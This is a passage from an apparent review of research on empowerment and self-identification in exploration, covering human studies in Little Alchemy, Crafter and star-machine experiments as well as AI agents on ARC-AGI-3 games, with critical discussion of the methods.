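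Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps by making learning more stable. A simpler explanation is that it teaches the agent to head for central places, which are closer to most goals. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two, because every form of pre-training they tested was based on empowerment. An agent trained only to go to the middle of the map might have done as well.

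Mantiuk and colleagues compared empowerment with other intrinsic rewards as preparation for a task. They trained their DreamerV3 agents with intrinsic rewards alone, then tested them in new layouts with only the task's reward. Novelty and information gain prepared the agents better than empowerment did for fixed worlds, but empowerment was better for random ones. Combining information gain with empowerment generally did at least as well as using either alone.

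## How people find and use what they can control

People explore unfamiliar games well without anyone rewarding them for it, so researchers have tested whether contingency and empowerment describe what they do.

### Picking out one's own character

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player controls one character that always looks much the same, which makes it easy to identify. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) describes simple video games without this help. To play effectively, the 124 players had to identify themselves among several candidates. They did this nearly optimally, while well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, even though these algorithms excel at much more complex games. Identifying oneself therefore seems to be a different ability from playing well.

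Suppose a screen shows four identical squares. One follows the arrow keys, and each of the others moves in one of four directions at random at every step. After each key press, an ideal player rules out every square that moved the wrong way. Each random square has a 1/4 chance of matching one key press and a 1/16 chance of matching two in a row. The player can therefore identify the right square after one press 42% of the time, after two presses 82% of the time and after three presses 95% of the time.

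Choi and colleagues' detector would have trouble here because its attention weights depend on what each part of the current image looks like. Four identical squares would get about the same weight however they moved. The ideal player compares each square's movements with the key presses, much as five-month-olds can tell live video of their own legs from video that doesn't follow their movements.

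A language model can start working out what it controls before it makes a move. *Reason to Play* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V3.2 played a game called *Zelda* and was given a list of actions but not the rules. Before its first move, the model wrote about 12,000 characters, mostly about which of the listed objects it might control, and considered what moves each possibility would allow. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) sets a harder version of the task for agents that combine vision and language. An agent shares a mirrored room with up to six others, some of which may have the same body colour, and has to work out which reflection follows its own actions.

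### Combining elements

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) examines what people do with their options in *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, which players can then use in later combinations. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The data covered 29,493 players and about 4.7 million attempts, and nobody paid the players or set them a goal.

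Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help make. "Human" can help make 83 others, and "alien" can help make one. This measure is a count of options rather than a channel capacity, and it includes combinations with elements the player doesn't have yet.

Players don't know the full list of combinations, so the researchers needed an estimate of what people would expect. They represented each element by a list of numbers that captures how its name is used in Wikipedia articles. One neural network then predicted whether a combination would work, and another predicted what it would make. The value of a combination c was

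V(c) = p(success | c) × Σ p(e | c) N(e),

where the sum runs over all elements e, p(e | c) is the predicted probability that c makes e, and N(e) is the number of elements that e should lead to. Suppose a combination has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, makes "human" with probability 0.8 and "alien" with probability 0.2. Using the true counts for N, its value is 0.5 × (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 1), or 33.3.

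The networks learned from parts of the real list, but Brändle and colleagues used only their predictions for combinations left out of training. The resulting values correlated strongly with the true ones (0.83). These predictions are a reasonable stand-in for common sense, though the networks may have learned things about this game that new players didn't know.

The main rival explanation was uncertainty, which favours elements the player has seldom used. Brändle and colleagues also considered whether players tended to reuse recent elements (recency) or simply wanted their combinations to succeed. They paired each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried, and fitted a regression to predict which was the real choice. A coefficient of 0.38 for estimated empowerment means each additional unit multiplies the odds that a combination was the real choice by about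 1.46, whereas a coefficient of 0.08 corresponds to a factor of only 1.08.

| What the analysis also took into account | Coefficient for empowerment |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.38 |
| Uncertainty and recency | 0.40 |
| Predicted chance of success | 0.12 |
| Actual success, by comparing successes with successes and failures with failures | 0.08 |
| Actual success and recency | 0.06 |

Uncertainty had a coefficient of 0.22 in the first analysis, though the method couldn't fully distinguish the effect of uncertainty from random choice. Recency had a coefficient of 1.76, partly because elements from a failed attempt stayed in the play area. The recency coefficient fell to 0.68 in a version without a play area.

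The last three rows matter most for empowerment. A combination that fails can't lead to anything, so a player who only wanted successes would also seem to seek empowerment. Once the analysis accounts for this, the effect of empowerment is much smaller but still clearly above zero. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because these analyses used different versions of the empowerment values. Still, much of the original effect seems to come from players choosing combinations that would work.

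Players were also more likely to continue after making elements with high empowerment. This fits the idea that having more options is rewarding, although an element with many uses also gives a player more to try. Success by itself made players less likely to continue, perhaps because people like to stop after a discovery.

### Taking away the meaning

Brändle and colleagues then made two versions of an earlier *Little Alchemy* game. *Tiny Alchemy* kept the familiar names and pictures. *Tiny Pixels* had the same combinations but used scrambled pictures and invented names such as "Vode" and "Phrime". Players earned 10 cents for every discovery and could stop whenever they liked.

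| | *Tiny Alchemy* | *Tiny Pixels* |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The effect of empowerment disappeared when the elements had no meaning, even though each element offered the same number of options as before. This is strong evidence that people relied on what they already knew, which let them guess that "human" would be useful before they had made one. An agent without such knowledge has to learn which elements are useful by trying them.

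Despite this result, the *Tiny Pixels* players may have been interested in empowerment. They had no way to know which unfamiliar symbols would be useful, but some may have noticed that one symbol kept producing new ones and used it more often. The empowerment model didn't learn during play, so it wasn't designed to detect this.

Children may also explore differently from adults. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* compares the two groups in the game *Little Alchemy* because earlier research found that children are more likely to seek out uncertainty, and because children bring different experience to the game.

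### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with artificial agents in a slightly simplified version of Crafter, the survival game in which Ji and colleagues' agent later sought control over its inventory. The analysis included 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who played for up to 20 minutes. The players watched a short video explaining the buttons, but were not told of a goal or shown a score.

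The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. One earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar regions, one for visiting varied states, and one for the game's achievements and for staying healthy. A fourth agent acted at random. None was rewarded for empowerment, so the experiment can't show how well an agent with that reward would have done.

Adults explored better than both agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure, including how many achievements they unlocked and how much of the map they covered. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach similar performance. Some of the adults' advantage may come from experience, since 54% of them had played *Minecraft* or a similar game, as had 77% of the children.

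Lidayan and colleagues computed empowerment from each player's own records. They described a state by what the player was facing and carrying, and by any recent improvement in health, food, water or energy. They left out movements, counted how often each remaining action led from one state to another, and used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the one-step channel capacity. They then summed this over all states.

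They compared this total with two other measures. Entropy measured how varied the player's states were, and information gain measured how much the player learned on average, with less credit for repeating the same action in the same state. People who unlocked more achievements tended to have higher entropy and higher empowerment, and both correlations were statistically significant. Information gain wasn't as consistently linked to achievements, perhaps because a player can gain plenty of information by trying actions that do nothing.

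The link with empowerment is weaker evidence than it seems. The total is a sum over states, so it tends to rise as a player reaches more states and tries more actions, whatever the player's reasons. Achievements also often create new states by changing what the player is carrying.

The calculation made this worse by assuming that untried actions could lead to any state with equal probability. Suppose there are 100 possible states and a player has tried one action once. In the records, that action looks perfectly reliable and every other action looks random. This is the same channel as the television with one button that keeps the current picture and another that picks a random one, so the state already scores 0.96 bits. Taken literally, the measure partly counts the states in which a player has tried any action.

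Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that varied experience may guide exploration better early on, and control may do so later. That is a sensible idea to try in an agent, but we can't tell from these records whether players changed their aims in that order.

Players may also have explored by setting themselves goals. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often also unlocked more achievements per attempt, with a correlation of 0.8. The group was tiny and the analysis was exploratory, but wanting meat or stone could lead a child to gain control without any general desire for control.

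### Choosing a machine

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, separated control from variety more directly. They showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. Yiu and colleagues didn't calculate empowerment, but it is easy to do so for a choice among the three slots:

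| What the machine made | Yiu and colleagues' description | Empowerment over the star's size |
|---|---|---|
| The same size from every slot | Controllable | 0 bits |
| A size that matched the slot | Controllable and variable | 1.58 bits |
| A random size from any slot | Variable | 0 bits |

The first machine is like the clock on the example screen. A player can predict what will come out, but the choice of slot doesn't affect it. The third machine is like the randomly blinking lamp.

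The participants then had to make new things. When each machine gained an extra-small slot, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the right one to make an extra-small star, compared with 33% by chance. They also did better than chance at making hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness. These results show that many participants understood the machines, but not that they valued empowerment, because anyone who wanted to complete the task had a reason to choose the machine that could do it reliably.

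Asking children and adults which machine they would keep is a better test of preference. For work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the machine that was both controllable and variable. For play, only 31% of children and 59% of adults chose it, and the children chose about evenly among the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work. So the children's preference for empowerment disappeared in play, where an intrinsic motive should have been easiest to see. The children may have been curious about the random machine, or some may have guessed.

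A second experiment with 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. The slot determined a star's size on one machine and its brightness on the other, while the remaining feature varied at random. Each machine has an empowerment of 1.58 bits if both features count, but if only size counts, the machine that controls brightness has none. To make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults picked the machine that controlled size, and to make brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults picked the other one.

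People can therefore ignore variation they don't control, even when it is easy to see. But the experimenters told people which feature mattered, much as Ji and colleagues told their program to count only the ball's position. The experiment doesn't show how people would choose between size and brightness if the experimenters named neither.

Yiu and colleagues also argue that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, but this isn't true of empowerment in the original sense. The second machine has a capacity of 1.58 bits before anyone understands it, and studying the random machine won't raise its capacity above zero. Learning helps people use the control a machine already offers, and can help them build or reach things that offer more control.

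### Games without instructions

The star machines came with demonstrations, and the Crafter players knew what their buttons did. Players get no such help in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the organisation ARC Prize. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players receive no instructions and aren't told the objective. They have to explore, build a model that predicts what will happen, and work out what counts as winning. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, adds that players aren't told what each action does. So in games where players move something, they have to find out which thing they move.

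ARC Prize also wanted to measure how efficiently players learn. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the scoring should allow a formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions. A player that takes hundreds of presses to find the controls should therefore score worse than one that takes a few.

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and frontier models scored under 1%. By late July, the agent in *OPINE-World* scored 78.4% on a community leaderboard. The only system ahead of it, NVIDIA's NOOA, scored 85.1% with a much stronger language model. Both systems add software to a language model, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the ones from March. By October, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), language models with effective supporting software could do well on the games. These results don't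 show how the systems worked out what they controlled.

The agent in *OPINE-World* can investigate parts of the game it doesn't yet understand, even when this doesn't lead towards a reward. This is closer to seeking information than to seeking control.

Prior knowledge helps in these games too. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, reports that both people and language models work out some mechanisms before triggering them, by comparing them with familiar things. Prior knowledge can also mislead. In the *Zelda* run, DeepSeek V3.2's character died when it touched an object called GOLD, and the model wrote that the name had suggested treasure. The paper suggests that future games could include mechanisms that contradict players' expectations, so that players have to rely less on what they already know.
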